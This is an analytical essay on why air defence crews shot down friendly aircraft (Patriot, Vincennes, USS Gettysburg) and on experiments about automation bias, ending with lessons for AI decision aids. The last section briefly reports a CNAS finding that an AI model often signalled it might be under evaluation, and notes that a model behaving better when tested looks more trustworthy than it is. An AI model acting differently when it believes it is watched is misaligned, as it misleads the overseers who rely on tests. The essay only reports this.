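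The Navy also started 15 training initiatives under its center for surface and mine warfare tactics. A new Office of Warfighting Advantage is responsible for getting lessons from accidents into future training. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, recommended sending the report to dozens of units.

These remedies address the right areas, but a budget and a count of initiatives don't show whether they work. Measuring how quickly crews notice when an exercise controller secretly disables their IFF would be more informative. Better software will make failures rarer, which is a large benefit, but it could also make crews less ready for the failures that remain, since they will have more reason to expect the data to be there.

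The Navy kept the same broad priorities in 2026. In his "Status of the Force" speech that January, Vice Admiral McLane, who commands the Navy's surface forces, said that the Red Sea had shown the need for "maximum redundancy", with every sensor and circuit on a ship working and spare parts to keep them working. Spare equipment would have helped Gettysburg, as long as the watch knew when to switch to it.

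McLane also said the Navy wants ships to have as many of their sailors as possible when basic training begins, so that fewer join just before deployment. This change could do more for teamwork because it would help watch teams stay together. But the surface fleet still had 6,559 unfilled jobs on 157 warships, an average of 42 per ship.

Gettysburg has since deployed again. The Navy reported the ship's return to Norfolk in March 2026 after five months of missions for Southern Command, the U.S. military command for Latin America and the Caribbean.

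### One bad night among many engagements

The shootdown happened during the Navy's most intense fighting at sea in decades. According to McLane's *Status of the Force Address as delivered* (2025), 26 American ships had operated within range of Houthi weapons by January 2025. In one attack the previous November, the destroyer USS Spruance successfully engaged three ballistic missiles, three cruise missiles and seven drones.

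The total number of engagements is less certain. *Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025) reports that ships fired 220 missiles and 160 shells in 380 engagements, but 380 is probably the number of weapons fired, since the missiles and shells add up to the same total. TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired* supports this reading, because it describes nearly 400 individual munitions.

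The error rate can be roughly estimated from the record of the destroyer USS Carney, which fired 71 missiles in 55 engagements, or about 1.3 each. If other ships fired at the same rate, 220 missiles would mean about 170 engagements. Gettysburg's two mistakes would be slightly more than 1% of those, compared with two of 11, or 18%, for Patriot in 2003.

That comparison makes Aegis look better than it should, because crews in the Red Sea faced far more real enemy targets than Patriot crews did in Iraq. The Houthis attacked American ships more than 200 times. Gettysburg's two shots also came from one misunderstanding, so they are closer to one failure than two.

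In many successful engagements, the target was easier to identify than the one Gettysburg's crew faced. Two days after the accident, at 3 a.m. on Christmas Eve, the crew of the destroyer USS The Sullivans detected a ballistic missile rising from Yemen and calculated that it was heading for Israel. In the 30 seconds it took the captain to reach the combat information center, they checked their systems and prepared to fire, and their interceptor probably destroyed the missile. McLane told this story to show what good training can do, and the crew did act quickly and carefully. But they did not have to distinguish the missile from friendly aircraft, because no friendly aircraft would climb out of Yemen on a ballistic missile's path.

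A better test of a crew's judgment is how it treats slow, descending contacts near a carrier at the end of a long night. Navy jets returned to their carriers throughout the campaign, and the Gettysburg accident is the only known case in which an American ship shot one down. That is encouraging, but the Navy's public totals, like the Patriot count from 2003, leave out any friendly jet that a crew mistook for a missile and then spared, as Gettysburg's crew did with the third F/A-18.

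## Which institutional features produced over-trust or appropriate skepticism?

Kahn and colleagues address this question most directly, arguing that the Army's choices biased Patriot crews toward trusting the system, while the Navy's biased Aegis crews toward human decisions. They published in November 2024, a month before USS Gettysburg fired on two American jets, so the accident is a fair test of an argument that could not have been adjusted to fit it.

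If the Army encouraged crews to trust Patriot and the Navy encouraged crews to question Aegis, Army crews should err mainly by following incorrect output, and Navy crews by disregarding correct output. The Tornado shootdown fits this pattern because the Patriot crew believed a false label. The F/A-18 shootdown fits less well because the officer in charge had not meant to let the system fire. The Vincennes crew disregarded a correct altitude, but they also believed a misleading IFF reading. The Gettysburg crew relied too much on failing equipment, which is the kind of mistake this argument would lead us to expect from an Army crew.

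### Who decides, and whom they believe

A "bias toward the human" could mean that people keep the authority to fire, or that they trust each other more than the machine. The Navy clearly leaves that authority with people, and the captains of both ships made the decision themselves. It is harder to show that Navy crews also trust people more than Aegis.

The Vincennes provides the best evidence that commanders relied on their operators' reports instead of checking the data themselves. According to the Department of Defense investigation, Captain Rogers did not usually read the data on his own console, because he thought his operators were better trained to do so. His air defense adviser testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Admiral Crowe defended this reliance as necessary because nobody can double-check every report in a battle.

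The investigation doesn't support the claim by Kahn and her co-authors that the Vincennes crew, trained to be skeptical of Aegis, failed to trust it when it was right. They write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, but it only recorded data that fitted a civilian flight. A sailor applied the "unknown assumed enemy" label, following the task force's standing order. One of the ship's doctrine statements could have applied such a label automatically, but only to tracks above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots. Aegis therefore gave the crew no identification to distrust. In a note, Kahn and her co-authors acknowledge that Navy research after the shootdown pointed to other causes, including the display and the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes (confirmation bias).

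Their case about the Army is stronger, because automatic fire was the preferred mode in the manuals and the training left out known errors. But they also report that in some of the Patriot incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. If Hawley is right that the batteries in the F/A-18 case were in automatic mode, this must refer to the Tornado, and changing the default mode alone would not have saved it, because a person was already approving the shot.

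### What the investigations found and what others inferred

In the table below, "found" means an official inquiry, or a commander reviewing one, named the feature as a cause or shortcoming. "Recorded" means an inquiry reported the feature without blaming it, and "inferred" means a later author made the connection.

| Feature | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | Vincennes, 1988 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
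| Default mode | Found: largely automatic operation | Found: largely automatic operation. Inferred: automatic mode turned an order to prepare into a launch | Recorded: the captain fired by hand | No public finding |
| Practice with false alarms | Found: training had not focused on them | Found: rote drills in place of judgment | Recorded: exercises needed targets that flew like airliners | No public finding |
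| Crew experience | Disputed: the Army found its training standard too low, but the RAF called the crew fully trained | Found: training standard too low | Found: inexperienced air defense coordinator | Found: little practice with the carrier |
| Independent sources of identification | Found: no data link showing the wider airspace | Found: no shared air picture | Found: adviser did not check the altitude himself | Found: IFF, data link and radar all impaired |
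| Reporting of equipment faults | Found: no cockpit warning of the transponder failure. Inferred: crews not told about known misclassifications | Inferred: crews not told about known misclassifications | No public finding | Found: new watch did not know that IFF was failing |
| Freedom to challenge | No public finding | No public finding | Recorded: one officer's doubt had no effect | Found: lack of forceful backup |
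| Pressure from rules of engagement | Found: rules too weak to protect a misclassified aircraft | No public finding | Recorded: rules stressed self-defense | Inferred: ships had to destroy anything not identified as friendly |

Hawley drew the inferences about Patriot, and Eyer drew the one about Gettysburg. The Defense Science Board examined the Patriot incidents together, so its criticism of automatic operation and the poor air picture doesn't show how much either contributed to each shootdown. The Army's criticisms of training are public only where Hawley quotes them.

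Independent identification is the only feature with an undisputed official finding in all four cases. The Vincennes crew had an independent source and did not use it, while in the other three cases it was missing or impaired. This suggests that an institution can help a crew more by giving it evidence that could contradict a label than by encouraging a general attitude toward machines. The crew also needs someone whose job is to look at that evidence. General Crist concluded that making an inexperienced officer the coordinator on Vincennes had removed a "double check" on the reports reaching Captain Rogers. He also thought Rogers depended even more on one adviser because he used command by negation.

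An empty cell may only mean that nobody looked for evidence of that feature. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, counted more than 70 references to Rogers in the official report on Vincennes and none to RCA, the company that built Aegis. He argues that the military officers who staff such inquiries tend to avoid blaming senior procurement officials. The finding about forceful backup on Gettysburg might reflect both what the Navy's investigators now look for and a real difference from the earlier cases.

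### What should a crew doubt?

Depending on the case, crews needed to doubt the machine's conclusion (such as a "hostile" label), the inputs behind it (such as an IFF reading), or their own expectation of what was about to happen. In the formula given earlier for updating odds, the old odds are the crew's expectation, the likelihood ratio measures how strongly the input should shift those odds, and the new odds are the conclusion. An error in either the expectation or the input can lead to a very confident wrong conclusion.

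Gettysburg's crew was wrong about both. In the earlier example, one contact in ten is really hostile and working IFF fails to recognize one friendly jet in 20. Suppose a crew that thought its jets had landed put the share of hostile contacts at nine in ten. The table shows the probability the crew would assign to a silent contact being hostile. All the figures are invented.

| What the crew believes | IFF is working | IFF is down |
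|---|---|---|
| The jets have landed | 99% | 90% |
| Jets are still flying | 69% | 10% |

Only the bottom-right cell is correct. A crew that learned about the IFF fault but still thought the jets had landed would remain 90% sure it was looking at an enemy. Improving only the equipment reports or only the flight plan might therefore not have prevented the shot.

Different institutional features help crews question the system's conclusions, its inputs, and their own expectations. Training with mislabeled tracks teaches crews to question conclusions, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed to do. A fault warning or a careful handover between watches gives them a reason to question inputs. In the F/A-18 case, the operators also needed to ask whether the second battery's report was independent of the first. Expectations are harder for a crew to correct on its own, so it helps to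 have someone outside the room who has different information and permission to object.

The Aegis computer on the Vincennes was set to challenge tracks by IFF once a minute, and it never recorded the military code from the airliner. The crew should have trusted that record and doubted both the single reading that conflicted with it and their own belief that an attack was coming. More skepticism about Aegis as a whole would not have helped them, and a scale running from "trust the system" to "trust the human" cannot represent this combination of trust and doubt.

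### Can an organization learn to be reliable?

Kahn and her co-authors treat trust as something an organization can shape. High-reliability theorists take a similar view but put more weight on daily habits. In the 1980s, Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied how aircraft carriers launched and landed jets with few serious accidents. They and later researchers found that such organizations studied small failures and let whoever knew most about a problem make the decision. Karl Weick, an organizational psychologist, emphasized mindfulness, which he described as constant alertness to small signs of trouble. The theory predicts accidents where these habits are weak and small mistakes can grow.

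Patriot units in 2003 fit this prediction. Hawley writes that they did not meet the standard of a high-reliability organization, and in 2017 he thought they still didn't. The Army moved people out of their posts before they became expert and measured readiness by drills. The Gettysburg's crew fits it too, because they kept resetting faulty IFF equipment without reporting the problem to the strike group.

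Gettysburg is an awkward case for the theory because it belonged to a carrier strike group, and a carrier was the original example of high reliability. Neither the carrier's crew nor the admiral's staff stopped the second shot. One explanation is that reliability is limited to well-practiced routines and doesn't automatically spread to the rest of the organization. A carrier lands jets many times a day, and everyone quickly sees a bad landing, but its strike group seldom has to stop one of its own ships from firing.

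Ding adds that researchers mostly studied military operations in which safety did not have to compete with other goals. A flight deck crew can usually delay a landing, but an air defense crew that delays may be hit. The theory is also too easy to apply after the fact, since almost any accident can be attributed to a lack of mindfulness. It would be more convincing if researchers had rated the crews' habits beforehand.

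### Were the accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complex systems have parts that interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled ones leave little time to stop a problem from spreading. Such systems also need contradictory kinds of authority. They need central control to keep fast-moving parts in step, but they also need local control because only people close to a strange problem may understand it. Perrow's theory therefore predicts that training and good habits can't eliminate unexpected combinations of faults.

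The F/A-18 shootdown is the best match. Ding writes that nearby Patriot radars following the same aircraft could create false missile tracks. In this case, a false track, an ambiguous order and a missile with its own seeker seem to have combined to kill a pilot whom the crew may never have noticed. The dilemma about authority appeared after the shootdown, when the Air Force required crews to ask for permission before firing, even though they had little time.

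Vincennes would also fit if the crew had confused two aircraft because of a changed track number. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, supports this explanation. She statistically compared the crew's recollections with the recorded data and interviewed Rogers. She concluded that the main problem was a lack of negative feedback (information that corrects an error) and that stress mattered less than the official investigators had thought. The comparison gives her study weight, but she used only unclassified records, and Rogers had an obvious interest in this explanation. Ding also points out that a reassigned track number is a foreseeable hazard and Aegis could have alerted operators to the change.

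The other two accidents look more preventable. Prewar tests had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, and Gettysburg's crew had logged the ship's IFF failures day after day. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found the Gettysburg accident entirely avoidable. Investigators usually have more reason to call an accident avoidable than inevitable, but here the crew's log supports their finding.

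Hawley calls the Patriot shootdowns normal accidents in Perrow's sense, although he also says they did not surprise him. He explains that specialists can predict the kinds of errors people will make with automation, but not when or how often. His position is sensible, but it weakens Perrow's theory, because people can often make a kind of error rarer if they can foresee it.

### Practical drift

Scott Snook, an Army officer and organizational researcher, offered another explanation in *Friendly Fire* (2000), his study of how two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people aboard. Among other problems, the helicopters were using the wrong IFF code for the area, as they had for a long time. Snook called the underlying process practical drift. During long quiet periods, each group adapts the written rules to its own work while assuming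 that everyone else still follows them. The differences do little harm until the groups suddenly have to act together.

Gettysburg fits this pattern better than the other three cases. Standing orders required working IFF, but the crew had grown used to faults and resets. The rest of the strike group could reasonably assume the ship met the requirement. The carrier and cruiser had also spent much of the deployment apart, so they had few chances to discover how their routines differed.

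Drift, a gradual change in practice that nobody chose, explains little about the Tornado shootdown, because the Patriot crew followed its rules and the rules were inadequate. On Vincennes, Rogers reorganized the watch deliberately, so that change was not drift. In the F/A-18 case, Central Command said that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but did not say which ones or whether they did so routinely. Drift would show up mainly in records of routine operations, which accident reports seldom include.

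Ding describes an accident in which drift seems to have begun with distrust. The commander of the destroyer USS John S. McCain found some automated functions of the ship's navigation system hard to understand, and got used to running it in a backup mode that removed built-in safeguards. In August 2017, about an hour after he switched to that mode, the ship turned into the path of a tanker and ten sailors died. An institution can therefore produce under-trust by giving people a system whose documentation doesn't explain what it does, and their workaround can be more dangerous than the automation they avoid.

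### Did the developers set the crews up to fail?

Ding thinks all these theories start too late, because they concentrate on what military organizations do once they have the equipment. The most important safety decisions often come years earlier, when officials write the requirements and contractors design the software. In the traditional "waterfall" method, developers complete each stage before starting the next, so the people who will use the system mostly test it near the end, when major changes are expensive. Ding expects this to produce confusing displays, hazards that nobody discovers, and known hazards that nobody fixes.

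His best evidence about Vincennes comes from Matt Jaffe, who worked on Aegis at RCA in the mid-1970s and had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier systems of the same kind. Jaffe wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, and recalls screaming at his boss about it. He says the Navy reviewed the software requirements in one meeting of a few hours. After the shootdown, Crowe recommended a display much like the one Jaffe had wanted.

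Jaffe gave his account decades later, after events had proved him right, so hindsight may have shaped it. A report by Congress's auditors is less open to this problem. It was published three weeks after the shootdown, but the auditors had finished their interviews before it, in March 1988. They found many limitations in the tests of Aegis, including conditions that let crews work out roughly when and from where a simulated attack would come. Passing such tests therefore showed little about how a crew would handle an ambiguous aircraft.

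On Patriot, Ding points to the poor IFF that exercises had already revealed, and to tests in which the system mistook aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. He also describes the opposite error, a missed threat, which neither over-trust nor under-trust at the console explains. In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud, which hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The computer's timing had become less accurate because the system had run continuously for so long. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the system for that long without restarting it.

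Ding explains why certain mistakes were likely better than he explains why one crew made them and another did not. The crew of USS Sides saw the airliner climbing, and the adviser on Vincennes could have read the altitude from the panel in front of him. Ding also relies partly on Hawley for his evidence about Patriot, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent investigators would be.

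Ding says the military typically used the waterfall method, so finding it behind three accidents doesn't show that it made accidents more likely. He offers one contrasting case, the software the Air Force used to schedule evacuation flights from Kabul in 2021. Its developers worked closely with users and fixed an outage within 12 hours. The case shows that such cooperation can solve problems quickly, but Ding acknowledges that it was a single mission, and the software didn't control weapons.

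Gettysburg's known but uncorrected software faults may further support Ding's recommendation, but that depends on which development method produced the faulty parts. Ding writes that the military was already moving Aegis toward more continuous software development, and public accounts don't show whether the faulty parts came from the older method or the newer one. If they came from the newer one, the accident would count against his recommendation.

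### What four accidents can show

The Army and Navy each have two accidents here, far too few to compare their error rates reliably. Two mistaken Patriot engagements out of 11 give a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 52% for the long-run error rate. That calculation also assumes that the engagements were independent and took place under similar conditions, an assumption that does not hold here.

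All four cases are in the comparison because something went wrong, so a feature they share may be just as common on uneventful days. Gettysburg's IFF failed about 11 times a day in the week before the shootdown, and the ship did not fire on a friendly aircraft in that time. Faulty IFF was dangerous, but it caused a shootdown only when other conditions were also present. To measure the danger, investigators would need to know how often other crews had the same faults and still recognized friendly aircraft.

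Few public records exist of crews correctly holding fire. Crowe mentions that USS Halsey warned away a potentially threatening Iranian F-14 the day before Vincennes fired, but only to show how tense the area was. Because the Navy was already investigating Gettysburg's encounters with two jets, it disclosed that the ship had spared a third. Nobody has published a count of how often Patriot crews rejected false missile tracks. If they did so many times, the Army's crews were more skeptical than the shootdowns suggest.

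The two services also had different jobs. Patriot crews in 2003 were defending places on land against ballistic missiles, with very little time to decide. Rogers was near an international airport during a gun battle, and Gettysburg was protecting a carrier after hours of attacks. The accidents span 36 years, during which both services changed their training and equipment. Any of these circumstances could explain what looks like a difference between Army and Navy culture.

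Secrecy makes it harder to tell which institutional features produced over-trust and which produced appropriate skepticism. The Defense Science Board's full report remains classified, and its public summary says there was "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure". The public version of the Vincennes report blacks out names, some of the medical experts' analysis and some of the settings in the ship's doctrine statements.

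Comparing organizations that used the same system would avoid some of these problems. The 2003 war provides a rough example, because four other countries contributed up to 22 Patriot units and the United States up to 40. The Board's summary attributes no mistaken shot to the other countries' units. But if all 62 units had been equally likely to make a mistake, American units would have made both of two mistakes by different units about 41% of the time. The summary also omits how many friendly aircraft each country's crews saw and how those crews had trained.

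## Do experiments show that training and accountability change how far people rely on automation?

Experiments can isolate some of the possible causes of over-trust, although the four accidents can't show which features of the Army and Navy caused it. Researchers randomly assign participants to different training, then show them all the same machine error.

Psychologists first had to show that automated aids can cause errors. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights, tracking a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events needing a response. These students knew that the aid sometimes erred and that the gauges never did. On six of the 100 events the aid stayed silent, and students who had it missed an average of 2.4 of the six, compared with 0.2 for students without it. On six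 others it gave a false instruction, and students followed about four of the six. Although they relied on the aid too much, students who had it still handled more of the 100 events correctly than those without it, 89 compared with 84.

### Practicing with an aid that fails

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether people check a machine more after they have seen it fail. In the experiment, 24 engineering students trained to run a simulated spacecraft life support system. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults during training.

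The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid missed two of them and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

| Error in the test | Saw missed alarms in training | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 18% | 22% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

A warning alone had little effect, but even the students who had only been warned became much more alert after the first missed alarm. Students who had learned that the alarm could stay silent still trusted the system's diagnoses as much as everyone else did. Conversely, in an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, false diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch the system more closely when no alarm was showing.

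The groups were so small (18% is two people) that the exact percentages mean little, but the pattern suggests that a crew needs to practice with each kind of failure. A Patriot crew trained on aircraft mislabeled as missiles might still overlook a missing friendly mark, which was the problem on Gettysburg.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, ran a larger version in 2010 with 88 students, all of whom had passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand. The aid gave some of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. After either five or 20 correct diagnoses, it gave everyone a wrong one. Nine of the students who had seen no earlier failure (20.4%) followed it, compared with two of those who had (4.5%). The number of correct diagnoses beforehand made no significant difference.

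The early failure also lowered students' stated trust in the aid, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses for that trust to recover. Even as their trust returned, they kept looking at 97% of the relevant readings, compared with 92% for the other students, and took no longer to decide. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, likewise found that an aid's failures affect people more than its successes do.

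This eases the worry that such training would make crews too suspicious to act, but doesn't settle it. The 2010 experiment counted the wrong diagnoses that people accepted but did not report the correct ones they rejected. It was also too short to show whether people keep checking after months of quiet duty.

Even people who check the readings can follow a wrong diagnosis. Of the 11 students who did so in the 2010 experiment, five had opened every reading that contradicted the diagnosis, but four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. An instruction to check the altitude would not have helped an officer on Vincennes who looked at the panel but, like those four students, could not correctly recall what it showed.

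### Warnings, reminders and a second person

Skitka's second experiment tested several simpler remedies, using the same simulated flights. Its 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Some were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others were told that they had to. A third group also heard an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the crews, the screen showed the word "Verify" with each instruction.

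Students who heard the explanation followed 2.6 of the six false instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training and 3.3 after being told that they must verify. The explanation did not reduce omission errors. The order to verify and the reminder on the screen had no significant effect on either kind of error.

Pairs of students did no better than individuals, which is more surprising given how much the Navy relies on having many people on watch. Across all crews, students followed 54% of the false instructions. If each member of a pair had independently been fooled 54% of the time, and either could have stopped the mistake, pairs would have followed only about 29%.

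This result may not apply directly to a ship, because the copilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, both students watched the same display, and they had no experience as a team. An experiment with 48 pairs could also miss a modest benefit. Still, the result fits the Vincennes incident, in which Rear Admiral Less and Commander Carlson each deferred to the ship because they assumed its crew knew more.

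Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias affects experts and teams as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Manzey had also worked on the experiments in which training helped. The two positions are compatible if "prevented" means eliminated. The explanation in Skitka's experiment cut commission errors by about a third, but students still followed more than two in five of the false instructions.

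### Being held responsible

The Navy holds a captain responsible for every shot. Experiments only partly support the idea that people check more carefully when they must answer for their mistakes.

Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, found less automation bias in a simulated cockpit among people who saw themselves as accountable. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* tested a task closer to air defense, in which 52 students identified friends and enemies with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less accurate aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among students whom the researchers had made accountable. Accountability apparently helped students calibrate their trust by relying less on the less accurate aid.

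Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested the same remedy on professional pilots of aircraft with computerized cockpits, who flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes erred. Making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, regardless of what the researchers had told them. But the researchers found this pattern afterward and had not assigned the feeling at random, so careful pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

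The results may differ because students in a laboratory have little at stake until someone tells them they will have to justify their answers, while pilots have carried that responsibility for years. A warship's captain is much more like the pilots, so if this explanation is right, punishing captains more severely would not make them much more careful.

What people are held accountable for may also matter. A captain who is judged on whether the ship survives has a reason to fire early, but would have a reason to ask about the ship's IFF if judged on whether the watch knew its state. The Gettysburg investigators applied something like the second standard after the accident, but nobody has tested whether it changes how other captains behave.

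### Identifying aircraft with advice from an AI

The older experiments used simple automation. In a more recent one, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries were asked to identify aircraft with advice from what they were told was an AI or a human analyst. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail, and practiced on five examples. They then judged ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features hidden. After each judgment, they usually received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether its source had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

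Reliance on AI rose and then fell as people knew more about it. Horowitz and Kahn combined people's factual knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience with it into one score. People with the lowest score had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI, which rose to a peak of 25% for those with a moderate score and fell to 16% for those with the highest. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

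This is a useful caution for a military that plans to teach its staff about AI, because a short introductory course might move people from the low end of the curve to its peak. But the experiment didn't test such a course. Participants already had different backgrounds, and people who know a lot about AI differ from others in many ways that a survey can't fully measure.

The curve also shows only how often people changed their answers, not how often they were wrong to do so. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice, so many of the switches can't fairly be called over-trust. People who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for people who got none right. It is sensible for people who do better on their own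 to switch less, whatever they think of AI.

### Why did West Point cadets do better?

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. Its analysis of mistakes used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to work out the right answer.

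Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%. Those percentages appear to include rounds with correct advice. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, so cadets were less than half as likely to be misled.

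The researchers suggest that West Point's teaching about AI and military decisions may explain the difference, but they acknowledge that they can't prove it. People were not randomly assigned to attend West Point. The cadets all attended an American academy and took the test three years after the public, who came from nine countries. Cadets also identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public. The statistical adjustment accounts for that gap, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, and people who can do a task have more reason to reject bad advice about it. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

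The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice at about the same rate, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. The researchers conclude that whatever protected cadets from bad advice did not make them readier to accept good advice. That conclusion looks doubtful. The cadets' rate is 229 rejections out of all 516 rounds in their analysis, but the advice should have been correct in only about 258 of those rounds. The cadets would then have rejected correct advice almost nine times in ten. Since they had done well in practice, many of these "rejections" were probably rounds in which they already had the right answer. If so, the figures don't show how much the cadets under-trusted the AI.

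Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they were told that the source of advice had been thoroughly tested and 4.6% when they were told it had not, while the public barely distinguished between the two. Considering how well a system has been tested is a good habit, but it did not help in this experiment because the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, regardless of what they said about testing. It would not help in practice either if the tests were as undemanding as those of Aegis in the 1980s.

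### Judging before seeing the answer

An organization could also require people to record their own judgment before the machine shows its answer. Once operators have seen a "hostile" label, they may repeat the computer's reasoning when they check it, as happened with the Tornado. A judgment made beforehand isn't influenced by the label, though it can still depend on the same faulty sensor.

Neither aircraft experiment tests whether judging before seeing the advice changes how much people rely on it, because every participant in both experiments judged first. A test would need to randomly assign some participants to see the advice immediately. It would also need to measure whether people trust the advice too little, since those who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to give it up.

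Some indirect support comes from a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, which found that the most effective designs get people to think critically about a system's output and verify it independently. Skitka's results suggest that people have to actually do the checking, since displaying the word "Verify" had no effect.

### Clinicians, fact-checkers and stated trust

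Experiments with working AI models show both kinds of miscalibration. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians read knee scans. An AI's help raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, cutting their mistakes by more than two-thirds. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes, or less than 2% of all readings, to automation bias. Discouraging clinicians from using the AI because of those mistakes would probably harm more patients than it would protect.

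In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment and less because they doubted the AI. They also put in less effort when the AI's prediction had high confidence. A person can therefore undervalue a machine's advice and still let it replace careful work. Training aimed only at making people more skeptical could lead them to undervalue the advice even more without making them work more carefully.

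Asking people how much they trust a system is a poor way to detect changes in how far they rely on it. In a 2023 National Intelligence University study, participants said they relied more on an AI's recommendations when it explained them better, but their decisions showed no such increase. This is another reason for caution about the interviews in which Aegis operators said they distrusted the system.

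### How much does a laboratory resemble a crew under attack?

Of the remedies an air defense force could adopt, practice with failures has the best experimental support. Explaining the typical errors has some support, the evidence for accountability is mixed, and simple reminders did not work. Other remedies, such as passing on equipment faults when the watch changes, forceful backup, more senior operators, a less automatic default mode and moving the authority to fire, are based on accident reports and investigators' reasoning. They may still be good ideas. Telling the next watch that IFF is down hardly needs experimental support, but whether junior sailors will contradict a captain after a lecture on forceful backup does need testing. Researchers could have studied this in the Navy TADMUS program's simulated combat information center.

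The experiments omit much of what made the accidents hard to avoid. Participants encountered a wrong output within a few hours at most, while a Patriot operator may go an entire deployment without seeing one. The students also didn't face the risk of being killed if they rejected correct advice. And researchers tested individuals or pairs, so the results don't cover over-trust that comes from commanders' orders or official procedures.

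The laboratory tasks were also easier in that they gave people something dependable to check against. Skitka's students knew that the gauges were always right, and the spacecraft's raw readings showed every wrong diagnosis, so these experiments tested whether people would check. Vincennes was a similar case, because the correct altitude was on the panel. On Gettysburg, the IFF display that the crew would have checked was itself failing, so a crew trained to cross-check every track could have done so carefully and still found no sign that an aircraft was friendly.

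## Do the lessons carry over to organizations that use AI decision aids?

An AI decision aid is software that uses machine learning to classify, rank, summarize or recommend, but leaves the formal decision to a person. Military staffs use such aids to find targets, and hospitals use them to find disease. This arrangement most resembles Patriot's semi-automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues studied the Army and Navy partly to draw lessons for AI, but how well those lessons apply depends on how closely an organization's work resembles air defense.

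### Differences that affect trust

| | Patriot and Aegis | AI decision aids |
|---|---|---|
| Modes and criteria | A few named modes and written criteria | Often open-ended output, based on learned patterns |
| How often people rely on them | Mostly in rare emergencies | Often many times a day |
| When errors become visible | Usually soon after a shot | Anywhere from seconds later to never |
| How often they change | Occasional upgrades, plus rules that Aegis crews enter | Sometimes dozens of changes within months |
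| Independent evidence | Radio, other radars and flight plans, but little time | Often available, if staff take the time to look |
| Effect of the user's expectations | The computer applies the same criteria whatever the operator hopes | Some models tend to agree with the user |

Engineers can trace a Patriot label back to the rules that produced it. *Off Target* (2026), a paper from the think tank CNAS, explains that they can't do this with a neural network, which learns its behavior from data. The difference matters less to operators, who can't study Patriot's criteria during an engagement either. But the Army could have read and narrowed those criteria before the war, while an organization that buys a neural network has to test it to find out what it responds to.

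Tests can mislead too. In some 2025 tests for harmful behavior, according to CNAS, the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be under evaluation. A model that behaves better when it detects a test will look more trustworthy than it is. This finding concerns language models and is weak evidence about software that only picks out vehicles in images.

People who use an AI decision aid constantly see far more of its output than a Patriot crew sees of real missiles. This should help them learn the aid's weaknesses, but only if they find out which outputs were wrong. A doctor may get a laboratory result within days, while an analyst who approves a wrong target may never hear about the mistake.

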